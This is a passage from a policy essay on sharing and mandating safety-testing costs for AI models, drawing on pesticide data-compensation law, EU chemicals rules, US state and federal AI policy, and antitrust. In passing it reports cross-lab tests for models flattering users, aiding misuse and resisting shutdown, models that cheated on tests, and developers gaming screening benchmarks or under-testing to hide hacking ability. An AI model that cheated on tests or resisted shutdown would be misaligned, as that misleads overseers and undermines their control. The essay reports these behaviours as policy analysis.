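Manufacturers argued that the government was taking their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that test data can be property if state law protects them as trade secrets, but it found no unconstitutional taking of data submitted after September 30, 1978, when the current rules were in force. It held that using trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978 for a competitor's application could be a taking because, as Boyd explains, the government had explicitly promised to protect them. The company could then claim compensation from the government. An AI regulator in the United States would therefore be wise to tell leaders, before they submit their test results, that followers may later rely on those results.

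Manufacturers also objected that private arbitrators were doing the work of judges. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), the Court held that Article III of the Constitution, which establishes the federal courts, allows Congress to choose binding arbitration with only limited court review. It did not decide whether the law gave arbitrators too little guidance on how much to award.

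### How arbitrators have set the price

The 1972 law required "reasonable compensation for producing the test data" and left the EPA to settle disputes. The agency struggled to find a formula, and an official told a House hearing in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it." In 1978 Congress gave that job to arbitrators and removed both the word "reasonable" and the reference to producing the data.

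Stauffer Chemical's dispute with PPG Industries over butylate, a corn herbicide, was the first to reach a decision under the new rules. The arbitrators found in 1983 that the tests PPG relied on had cost Stauffer $2.93 million, not counting tests that largely duplicated others. They charged PPG half of this, $1,465,000, plus 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, for every pound of butylate it sold from 1983 to 1992. They added the charge per pound because relying on Stauffer's data had let PPG enter the market about five years early. PPG had also copied Stauffer's labels, which counted against it. Coil calculates that the charge per pound would come to about $14 million, which would bring PPG's total payment to more than five times the cost of the tests.

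Coil considers this a mistake. If a follower has to pay for the time it saves, relying on the data costs it about as much as repeating the tests, which restores the barrier Congress wanted to remove. PPG made the related legal argument that arbitrators could award only a share of the testing cost. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected it in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), finding that Congress had deliberately left the formula to the arbitrators. PPG's separate claim that Stauffer had misrepresented evidence remained undecided. The ruling went against Coil's reading of the law, but it does not refute his economic objection.

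A later award was based only on the cost of testing. Griffin had relied on 118 studies by Cheminova to register products containing the insecticide malathion. It argued that it should pay less than half because it had a smaller share of the market. The arbitrators decided that costs should be divided according to each company's opportunity to compete, not its market share. Because both companies had the same opportunity, the arbitrators split the inflation-adjusted cost almost equally. Griffin's share was $13,264,090.

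Griffin did not pay, and argued that the only available penalty was losing its registration. In *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), the same district court ruled that courts can enforce these awards. Cancelling the registration would have stopped Griffin's sales, which had begun more than three years earlier, but Cheminova would have received nothing. The arbitration had taken about 18 months, including 11 days of hearings with 16 witnesses.

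Other companies have divided costs by market share. Syngenta and Drexel did so for data on the weedkiller atrazine after an arbitration, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* (2016). In a 1985 dispute between FMC and Tricon over the insecticide ethion, the arbitrators declined to choose between equal shares and market shares. But they decided that the bill should include interest and inflation, and that any division by market share should use the companies' expected future shares. The companies then settled.

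### Joint registration under EU chemicals law

The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, goes further than FIFRA by making companies register together. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies with the same substance submit most of their safety data jointly, through a lead registrant. A company that registers later usually buys a letter of access, which lets it rely on the joint data but normally does not give it ownership of the studies. It can submit some data separately if, for instance, submitting them jointly would be disproportionately expensive or it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies.

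REACH forbids a newcomer from repeating vertebrate animal tests that earlier registrants have carried out. The newcomer has to ask for those studies, and both sides must make every effort to agree on a fair price. If they cannot agree, ECHA examines how hard each side tried. It can let the newcomer refer to the studies, but it does not set the price, and the owner can claim a share of the cost in a national court. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary as part of a registration, others can use it for free.

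The European Commission's 2013 review of REACH found that registration costs were a particular burden on small and medium-sized companies, and called for more transparent cost sharing. Newcomers were often quoted a single price for a letter of access, with no breakdown. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2016/9 therefore requires companies to list the cost of each study and to justify administrative charges separately. A company pays only for the information its own registration requires, which helps companies that need fewer tests because they handle small quantities. If the companies cannot agree on how to divide the costs, each pays an equal share. Their agreement must also normally provide for refunds to earlier members when another company joins.

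These rules make it easier to challenge an excessive charge, but they do not guarantee that a small company can afford the price. ECHA reduces its own fees for smaller companies, but data owners have no general duty to do the same.

### Dividing the cost of AI tests

In the earlier invented example, a leader spends $60 million on testing. Suppose that three followers may rely on all of it, and that the four companies together earn $600 million from their models. They could divide the bill equally or in proportion to revenue:

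| Share of revenue | Equal payment | Equal payment as a share of the company's revenue | Payment in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $15m | 6.25% | $24m |
| 30% | $15m | 8.3% | $18m |
| 20% | $15m | 12.5% | $12m |
| 10% | $15m | 25% | $6m |

An equal division is simple and needs no sales figures, but the smallest company gives up a quarter of its revenue. A division by revenue takes 10% from each, but a company that gives away an open-weight model may earn almost nothing from it and so pay almost nothing, even if millions of people use the model. A company that sells many products could also assign the model's revenue to its other products. Because AI companies' sales can change within months, the arbitrators' advice to use expected shares would be hard to follow. The companies could instead make provisional payments and correct them once they knew their actual sales.

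Followers would probably arrive one at a time, so the leader would need refunds of the kind REACH requires. With equal shares, the first follower pays the leader $30 million. The second pays $20 million, which the leader and the first follower split equally. The third pays $15 million, which the three earlier companies split equally. Each of the four companies has then paid a net $15 million. The leader still carries most of the risk, because it pays the full $60 million if no follower relies on its tests.

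### Which costs to share

Of the $60 million, $36 million went to developing test methods and $24 million to running them on the leader's model. A company that hosts the leader's open weights unchanged could fairly contribute to both. A company that distilled a closed model has to run most of the tests again, so it should contribute only to the methods. If four such contributors split the cost of the methods equally, each would pay $9 million. A follower would then spend $33 million on testing, compared with $60 million if it developed the methods itself. But followers can use many published methods for free today. Charging for them could discourage a company that tests voluntarily, so a charge makes sense only where the law already requires the tests.

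The leader will also have paid for methods that did not work. Pesticide manufacturers complained in 1977 that competitors who relied on successful research had no obligation "to support the failures." Charging followers only for the methods that succeeded gives a leader less reason to try uncertain new ones, but charging them for everything makes them pay for the leader's mistakes as well.

A trade group for smaller pesticide companies proposed a compromise in which companies would share one and a half times the original cost of the data or the cost of reproducing them, whichever was less. Suppose the leader spent $20 million of its $36 million on methods that worked and $16 million on methods that did not. One and a half times $20 million is $30 million, which covers $10 million of the $16 million spent on failures. But if a company that knew which methods worked could rebuild them for $15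 million, the shared amount would fall to $15 million and include nothing for the failures. Reproducing AI tests is likely to cost less than inventing them, so this limit would often remove the allowance for failure. A fixed addition without the limit would be better, as long as the leader had to show what it had spent.

A test that reveals a danger should count in full. It is not a failure in this sense, and followers may learn more from it than from a favourable result.

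Delay is harder to deal with. Suppose the follower is a copier that can rely on all the leader's results and so releases its model two months sooner. In the example, the earlier release is worth $100 million to the copier and costs the leader $60 million. If the copier pays half the cost of testing, the leader receives $30 million and is still $30 million worse off than if the copier had run its own tests. A payment between $60 million and $100 million would leave both companies better off.

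The butylate award follows that logic, and Coil's objection applies to it. At $100 million, the copier gains nothing by relying on the tests. Even a smaller charge for time saved makes the copier pay for bringing competition sooner, which benefits customers. The case for leaving delay out of the charge is stronger. The leader would then recover less than it lost, but the charge would cover only the evidence the follower used.

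Sharing the cost of tests gives a leader a better reason to test thoroughly than a fixed period of exclusivity does. If it expects to split the bill equally with three followers, an extra dollar of testing costs it only 25 cents. But it could also make its rivals help pay for unnecessary tests or for other expenses added to the bill. A regulator could limit this by specifying which kinds of test qualify and requiring itemised accounts like those the EU demands for chemicals.

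### Objections to compulsory payment

Cheminova and Griffin sold the same active ingredient, malathion, so Cheminova's studies were also evidence about Griffin's products. But few of a leader's test results apply to most followers' AI models. A follower forced to pay for results that do not apply would be subsidising a competitor, and the payment might make its untested model look as if it had been assessed. A follower should therefore pay only for results that an equivalence test has already shown to apply to its model.

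REACH's ban on repeating tests exists to spare animals. A similar ban in AI would do harm, because a second team that tests a model may find a fault that the first missed. Pesticide manufacturers made a similar argument in 1972, saying that repeated tests would help establish whether a product was safe. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the point holds where results are uncertain.

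Arbitration is also slow compared with the life of an AI model. The malathion case took 18 months, and the leader's model in the example is obsolete after 12. FIFRA lets the follower start selling before anyone has settled the price, which protects it from a leader that stalls. But the follower may have withdrawn its model or closed down by the time the arbitrators set the price. Taft notes that owners of pesticide data often don't pursue companies that have abandoned their registrations. A follower could instead pay a deposit before release, based on a standard formula, and the arbitrators could adjust it later.

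Making followers pay also depends on an authority that can bar them from the market if they refuse. The EPA has that power over pesticides, and US courts can add a money judgment. In 2015 a court confirmed an arbitration award against Tagros, an Indian manufacturer that had refused to sign a $500,000 settlement with a group of data owners (Bergeson & Campbell, *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award*, 2015). A judgment is much less useful against a company with no assets or sales in the US, and a developer that releases open weights from abroad may have neither.

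High charges can shut out small companies that are willing to pay something. The US Justice Department warned Congress in 1977 that pesticide companies might price their data "out of reach of small competing manufacturers." If four companies split a $60 million testing bill equally, each would owe $15 million, nearly three times DeepSeek's disputed figure for the cost of training V3. The $60 million figure is deliberately high, and each company's share of $5 million in tests would be only $1.25 million. Still, the leader would decide how much to spend, and its smaller rivals would have to pay part of the bill. Dividing costs in proportion to revenue, capping the total and allowing payment in instalments would all reduce this risk. Letting every company run its own tests and owe nothing, as FIFRA does for applicants, would also help.

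## Requiring every developer to test

Pesticide law lets a follower run its own tests and owe the first company nothing. An AI law could go further and require every developer to test its own model before release. This requirement would cover distilled and independently trained models, whose developers can seldom rely on a leader's results.

In the earlier invented example, if the follower must also test for two months, the leader earns an extra $60 million, which happens to equal its own testing bill. It earns this whether the follower copied the model or built its own. Customers wait two months longer for a second supplier, but that supplier then offers a tested model.

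If the law requires the leader to test but not the follower, the leader is worse off than under a voluntary system, because it can no longer cut its tests short when a rival that hasn't tested its model is close behind. The law also has to specify how thoroughly developers must test. Otherwise, a follower could comply by testing its model with a small token budget, which can hide much of the model's hacking ability.

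### What triggers the duty

Few people want a student's chatbot to go through the same tests as a leading model, so the law needs a criterion that separates the two. Legislators have mostly used training computation and company revenue, but they could also use the model's measured abilities.

Suppose a leader with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A small company with $80 million in revenue then trains a model with 80 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the leader's total. The company finally trains its model on 4 billion tokens of answers from the leader's model, which adds less than a ten-thousandth to the computation. Both models solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks.

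| Trigger | Applies to the leader? | Applies to the follower? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Yes | No |
| Solves at least 30 of 100 hacking tasks | Yes | Yes |

A compute threshold is easy to apply. A developer knows before training whether it will cross the threshold, and a regulator can check this against records of chip use. But over time, developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computation. If the computation needed for a particular skill falls by a factor of three each year, a skill that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A fixed threshold would then cover the leader but miss later followers. Lowering it would cover more of them, along with many models that pose little danger.

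Revenue shows reasonably well what a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to what its model can do. The follower's model is as good at hacking as the leader's, so it is just as useful to an attacker, however much the follower earns. A revenue trigger also treats identical models differently if one belongs to a start-up and the other to a conglomerate. It is particularly weak for developers that give their models away.

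A capability trigger comes closest to the actual concern, but someone has to measure the model to know whether the duty applies. A short screening test could do this. One attempt at each of 20 hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most $15,000 at $15 per million tokens. The rule could require full testing for any model that solves at least one task. A model with a 40% chance on each task would almost always solve at least one. A model with a 5% chance would solve none about 36% of the time, so regulators worried about weaker models would need a longer screening test.

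Developers could also lower their models' scores on a published screening test by removing similar problems from the training data or by running the test carelessly. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to remove similar problems, but then a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will need further testing. The most workable rule would probably combine a low compute threshold, which decides who must take the screening test, with a capability threshold, which decides who must do the remaining tests. Revenue could determine how much financial help a company gets with testing, without changing the evidence it has to produce.

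### State laws

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most advanced models. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires third-party audits.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller developers above the threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but do not have to publish risk assessments.

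Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that this law, too, places most obligations on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin in January 2028. A follower that stays three months behind the leaders could release several generations of models before then.

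The small company in the example falls outside California's law because its model used less computation than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 used roughly a thirtieth of that amount. A company that lightly retrains someone else's open weights also falls outside the law, since it uses far fewer operations itself. If the small company had used five times as much computation, it would have passed the threshold but avoided the heaviest duties because of its low revenue.

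The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly addressed this by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the rate implied by DeepSeek's disputed figure of $5.6 million for V3, the small company's training would cost about $41 million, so the clause would have covered its model. But a regulator would have had to show that the company distilled the model, and the dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard that can be. A rule based on what the model can do would not require that proof. New York has since overhauled the act.

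These laws mainly require large developers to disclose how they manage risk. That makes it embarrassing to do little, but the laws do not set tests that every model must pass. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the value of releasing earlier. In the invented example, a follower loses $40 million in sales if it delays release by two months.

### The federal framework

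President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The order sets up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. Participating developers then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The Federation objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

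Some officials wanted the review to be mandatory. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the president's adviser David Sacks secured the voluntary approach and the 30-day limit. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Officials described it to selected companies at the White House on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but not open models. Its sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that the review would focus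 on top products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Followers could escape this definition by publishing their weights, which would make their models open. Even a follower that keeps its weights private may never have a state-of-the-art model, because it is a few months behind. Its model could be as good at hacking as one that the government thought dangerous enough to review in the spring, but by autumn the leaders would have better models. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this problem.

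The exemption for open models looked temporary almost immediately. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same August 4 meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the capabilities of the leading models. Under that threshold, an open model several months behind the leading ones might still be exempt.

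Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. The public therefore has no official text showing whether the administration made the change.

If the review delays a release by a month, the leader in the invented example loses $20 million when the follower is a copier and $50 million when the follower works independently, while a follower outside the framework loses nothing. The actual delay may be shorter, since a developer could run its own tests during the 30 days. But Axios reported that the framework would limit employees' access to the model during the review, and that officials wanted models as close to release as possible. Both conditions make it harder for a developer to run its own tests during the review.

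Trump and six companies signed a separate safety accord on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord comes closer to a common duty than the review framework, and it includes companies that release open weights. But it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open model in Raschka's December comparison.

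### Approval before release

A duty to test still lets the developer decide whether the results are good enough. Under approval regulation, which is used for new drugs, a company cannot sell a product until a regulator has examined the evidence and approved it. A regulator could therefore block a follower that runs every required test and still tries to release a dangerous model. Approval would also produce an official finding about the leader's model. The developer of a close copy could rely on that finding, as the maker of a generic drug relies on the FDA's finding about the original.

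In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that a simple version of the drug approval system would fit advanced AI badly. A regulator would struggle to define the product, because developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. The possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them, and some could spread far beyond the buyer. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, and they think regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other AI rules and from better tests.

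Salvador (2024) is more optimistic. *Certified Safe* proposes that companies running the largest AI projects need permission before starting a large training run and again before deploying the model. Salvador acknowledges several difficulties, including companies that deploy without permission, tests that may be unreliable, and the need to keep safe models from overloading the approval system. Requiring permission to train would do little about fast followers, because a project like the small company's could be too small to need it even if the finished model matched the leader's. For such companies, approval would have to depend on a screening test before release.

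Opponents also worry about the power that approval gives a government. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, perhaps first on safety and later on speech. The government has already restricted access to some models. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It launched the model widely only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light.

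The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Either way, the arrangement lacks the feature that would help most with free-riding, a known standard that applies to every developer. A government that intervenes case by case will tend to notice the most prominent model first, which is usually the leader's.

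A formal approval law could limit these abuses better than informal pressure does. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear requirements and let the executive temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully require clearance without existing statutory authority or a new law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put federal oversight of advanced models under civilian leadership.

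A less drastic form of approval would let a developer file its test results and release the model after a fixed period unless the regulator stopped it. US drug law has a similar rule for human trials, which a company may start 30 days after filing its plans with the FDA unless the agency objects. An understaffed regulator would not hold up releases past the deadline just by being slow. But it might let a dangerous model through, and if the weights were open, it could not undo the release.

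A short, predictable waiting period burdens a follower much less than an open-ended review. It would suit the first years of such a law, with full approval required only for models that screening shows are close to posing a severe danger. Regulators don't yet have tests reliable enough to justify making every model wait for approval.

### Whether testing rules protect the leaders

Opponents of testing rules often argue that the rules protect the companies that already lead. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If full testing costs $5 million, the leader in the example pays 0.025% of its annual revenue and the small company pays 6.25%. Large companies also have lawyers and government-relations staff, and they may help write the rules.

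The federal framework has drawn this criticism even though it is voluntary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will entrench closed models that the government has reviewed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these organisations argue secrecy favours the biggest developers because only those developers know the rules.

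This last complaint is well founded, but it is an argument against secret rules, which are far harder for a small company to follow than published ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself wants more enforceable federal rules.

People also disagree about whether the exemption for open models helps companies trying to catch up. Nolan reports one view that it helps them because they face fewer obstacles, and another that it hurts them because customers may prefer a model the government has reviewed. Both could be true, since a bank might pay more for a reviewed model while a start-up looking for the cheapest one would not. The exemption would then help followers whose customers care least about safety and hurt followers that would have tested anyway.

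The cost objection is strongest against rules that apply to every developer, regardless of what its models can do. A capability trigger removes much of the objection, because a company whose model solves none of the screening tasks would have no further obligations. The remaining companies would have models about as dangerous as a leader's, and the public has as much reason to want safety evidence from a company with 50 employees as from one with 5,000.

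A government can reduce what a small company pays without accepting weaker evidence. The FDA waives its application fee for a small company's first drug, but the company still has to run the trials. For AI, a government could offer free access to the screening test, subsidised testing or public computing power. The small company in the example could also use published methods, so its main expense would be running them.

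Even with subsidies for testing, a start-up with little money may not survive a two-month delay that a large company would barely notice, because the subsidies would not replace lost sales. Investors might put less money into followers as a result, and customers would pay higher prices for longer. A legislature could reasonably accept these effects for models that can attack computer networks on their own, but they would be much harder to justify for a model that is merely good at writing.

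### Developers abroad and open weights

When a foreign company sends an unapproved drug to the United States, the FDA can have it stopped at the border. If the drug is already on sale, pharmacies can pull the remaining stock. Neither measure works for model weights that people have downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. A testing duty therefore has to apply before a developer publishes the weights, but a developer abroad may have no reason to obey it.

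In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the White House framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it depends on developers that want to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in the same article that the best open models are largely Chinese. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thinks the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably does not want.

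Governments have more influence over a foreign developer that wants to sell in their country. Moonshot and Alibaba, for example, publish weights but also charge for access to their models. A country could bar a company from selling AI services there unless it tested each model before releasing the weights anywhere. The EU's rules come closest to this, since they apply to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, and the Commission can order a model off the market. The threat is weaker when a company has less interest in that market, and a developer that earns nearly everything at home or publishes weights for prestige could ignore it.

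Companies that host open models are easier for the law to reach. The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, so many businesses use them through a hosting company that has offices, customers and assets in the country. The law could require the host to show that someone had tested the weights, to test its own filters, and to watch for misuse. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so applying that requirement literally would amount to a ban. It would be more practical to require a defined set of tests and hold hosts liable for breaches.

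Companies that host the same model can also share testing costs fairly. If ten companies host the same unmodified weights, one set of tests on those weights would be good evidence for all of them. If the tests cost $5 million, each host's share would be $500,000. Without a cost-sharing rule, every host would prefer that another paid first, which recreates the free-riding problem among the hosts. Data compensation like that used for pesticides fits this case better than it fits a leader and a company that distilled its model.

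Hosting rules would protect the hosts' customers and make casual misuse harder, but they would not stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that runs the weights on its own chips. Once a developer releases a model that is dangerous in such hands, no rule on hosting, purchasing or sales can fix the problem.

Governments can also refuse to buy untested models. This requires no new power over foreign companies, and a large buyer can write testing requirements into its contracts. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes US officials considering security warnings and limits on government purchases as alternatives to a ban. The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Customers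 would then know where a model came from, but not whether anyone had tested it.

Sanctions are the bluntest option. The Commerce Department has considered adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which Axios describes as effectively cutting off US access without a licence. Formally, the list restricts what others may supply to a company, so it would affect chips, cloud services and business contracts more directly than weights that Americans have already downloaded. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government had taken no such action over distillation.

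Fedasiuk supports action against fraudulent access to American models, but expects Chinese developers to keep progressing without that access. If so, penalties for copying would leave them free to skip tests on models they build independently. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Technical defences like this one protect the original developer's investment, but they give followers no reason to test their own models.

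Restrictions based on nationality have a similar defect. A ban on Chinese models would exclude even those that had been thoroughly tested, while admitting untested American ones. In Gray Swan's tests, the two models that cheated most came from large American companies. A company that faces sanctions whatever it does also gains nothing by testing. If the aim is to get followers to test, access to customers, hosts and government contracts should depend on evidence about the model, and a foreign developer that supplies the evidence should get the same access as a domestic one. Governments may have other reasons to exclude a supplier, such as fear of espionage, but safety tests cannot settle those.

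## Testing methods and evaluators shared by developers

Developers can share testing methods even if each has to test its own model. In the earlier invented example, each company would spend $36 million developing methods and $24 million running them, so four companies working alone would spend $240 million. If they split the cost of developing one set of methods, they would pay $33 million each, or $132 million in total. All four models would still be tested, so no company would have to show that its model resembled another.

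### What each kind of sharing saves

Developers that share testing methods don't each have to pay to invent them. They may also save time, because a test that is ready before the model is finished doesn't hold up the release. If ready-made tests cut the leader's delay from two months to one, it would gain $20 million in sales if the follower copies the leader and $50 million if the follower works independently.

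A company that shares a finding about a hazard, such as a new jailbreak, saves other developers from having to search for it. They still have to check their own models and fix any that are vulnerable. The time saved usually matters more than the money, since attackers may find the same weakness.

Developers save hardly any money by testing one another's models, because someone still has to run the tests on each model. If they also test their own models, the cost of running the tests doubles. In return, they get a second opinion from people who use different methods and have no reason to overlook a rival's faults, though they may have a reason to exaggerate them.

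A shared evaluator can pay once for methods, specialist staff and equipment, then use them to test every developer's model. This saves money if its tests replace the developers' own.

| Arrangement for four models | Developing methods | Running tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company works alone | $144m | $96m | $240m |
| The companies share methods and each tests its own model | $36m | $96m | $132m |
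| A common evaluator develops the methods and runs every test | $36m | $96m | $132m |
| The companies share methods, and a rival or common evaluator repeats every test | $36m | $192m | $228m |

Four companies that share methods can therefore afford to have two teams test every model and still spend less than they would alone.

However, developers who rely on the same methods can all miss the same fault. Suppose all four models share a fault and any one method has a 70% chance of revealing it. Four independently developed methods would have a 99% chance of revealing it at least once, and the company that found it could warn the others. Developers would do well to share routine tests but keep developing some of their own.

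Voluntary sharing can create a new free-riding problem. If one of the four companies drops out, the other three each pay $12 million for the methods instead of $9 million. If they then publish the methods, the company that dropped out can use them for free. If they don't, that company may test its model badly, and the public bears the risk.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each company ran its internal tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting being shut down. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions correctly,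 resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or deceived people.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. Each company reported some results that favoured the other, which eases the worry that rivals would exaggerate each other's faults.

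The exchange came too late to affect any release. By the time the companies published their results, they had already released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have avoided sharing unreleased models because they feared competition regulators. It is equally plausible that they wanted to keep new products from a competitor.

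No follower took part in the exchange, and such exchanges become more expensive as more companies join. If four companies each ran $24 million of tests on each of the other three's models, the 12 sets of tests would cost $288 million. A shared evaluator could test each model once for a total of $96 million.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which members tell one another about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities.

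Felstead's list includes at least one follower, Amazon, but none of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation. A jailbreak that works on a member's model may also work on those companies' models, and a warning shared only within the Forum would not help them fix it. Felstead also notes that very few details about how members share information are public, so outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly this happens.

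### The antitrust risk

Companies that cooperate on safety might break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

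Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to sharing tests than to acting together on the results. If four developers shared a test for hacking ability, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. They would take a greater legal risk if they also exchanged prices or release dates, or agreed to hold back any model that failed. Felstead argues that an agreement to pause development when tests reveal a danger could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output.

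Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies even from lawful cooperation, partly because successful plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses. In November 2025, Felstead proposed several remedies, including that Congress expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would let developers make such agreements in response to specific dangers, for a limited time and through a transparent process open to review.

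Congress could also exempt the sharing of AI safety information from antitrust law, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could reissue the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024 and add explicit protection for safety research. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out, though this would take more work.

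The law already seems to allow developers to share testing methods, so new guidelines would probably be enough for that. An exemption for joint pauses needs more care, because leading developers could use a pause, or an agreement to shun untested models, to hold back competitors. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring any group that uses the exemption to admit followers on equal terms.

A shared evaluator avoids much of the problem because each developer deals with the evaluator rather than with its rivals. The evaluator must still keep each developer's unreleased results from the others.

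### Whether to publish the tests

A follower can run a published test without anyone's permission, but it can also train its model on the questions. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The benchmark may also have become too easy as models improved.

An evaluator can keep some tasks secret to check whether a model's high score comes from training on the published ones. Suppose a model solves 95% of 200 published tasks but only 70% of 200 secret tasks of the same difficulty. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about eight percentage points, so the developer has probably trained the model on the published tasks or on something very similar.

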